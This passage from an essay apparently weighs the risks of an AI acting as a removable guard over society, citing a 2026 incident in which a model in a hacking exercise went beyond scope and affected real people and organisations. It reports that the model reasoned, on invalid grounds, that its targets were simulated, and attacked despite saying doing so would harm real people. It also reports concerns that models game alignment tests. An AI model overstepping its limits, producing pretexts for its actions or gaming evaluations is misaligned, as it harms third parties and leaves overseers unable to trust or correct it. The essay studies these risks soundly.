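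An accident in July 2026 provided some evidence of inclination. AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then repeated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. This matters because a guard has to distinguish Colin's real reasons for sacking Ruth from pretexts, and these models produced pretexts for their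 own actions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether more capable AI systems might try to weaken or overthrow human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Nobody is therefore in a position to say that p is above 83 per cent, although this evidence doesn't rule out a benevolent superintelligence. Weak monitoring also makes a removable guard less safe, because people can't switch off an AI in time if they don't notice it has gone wrong. States that use AI to find refuge places and draft legal claims have less to fear, since such a system can fail without taking control of anybody.

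AI leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about how much power to hand over to AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both supported keeping humans in charge. Newsweek reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. A removable guard would fall between the two, because it would have only one task, but that task would be to police everyone.
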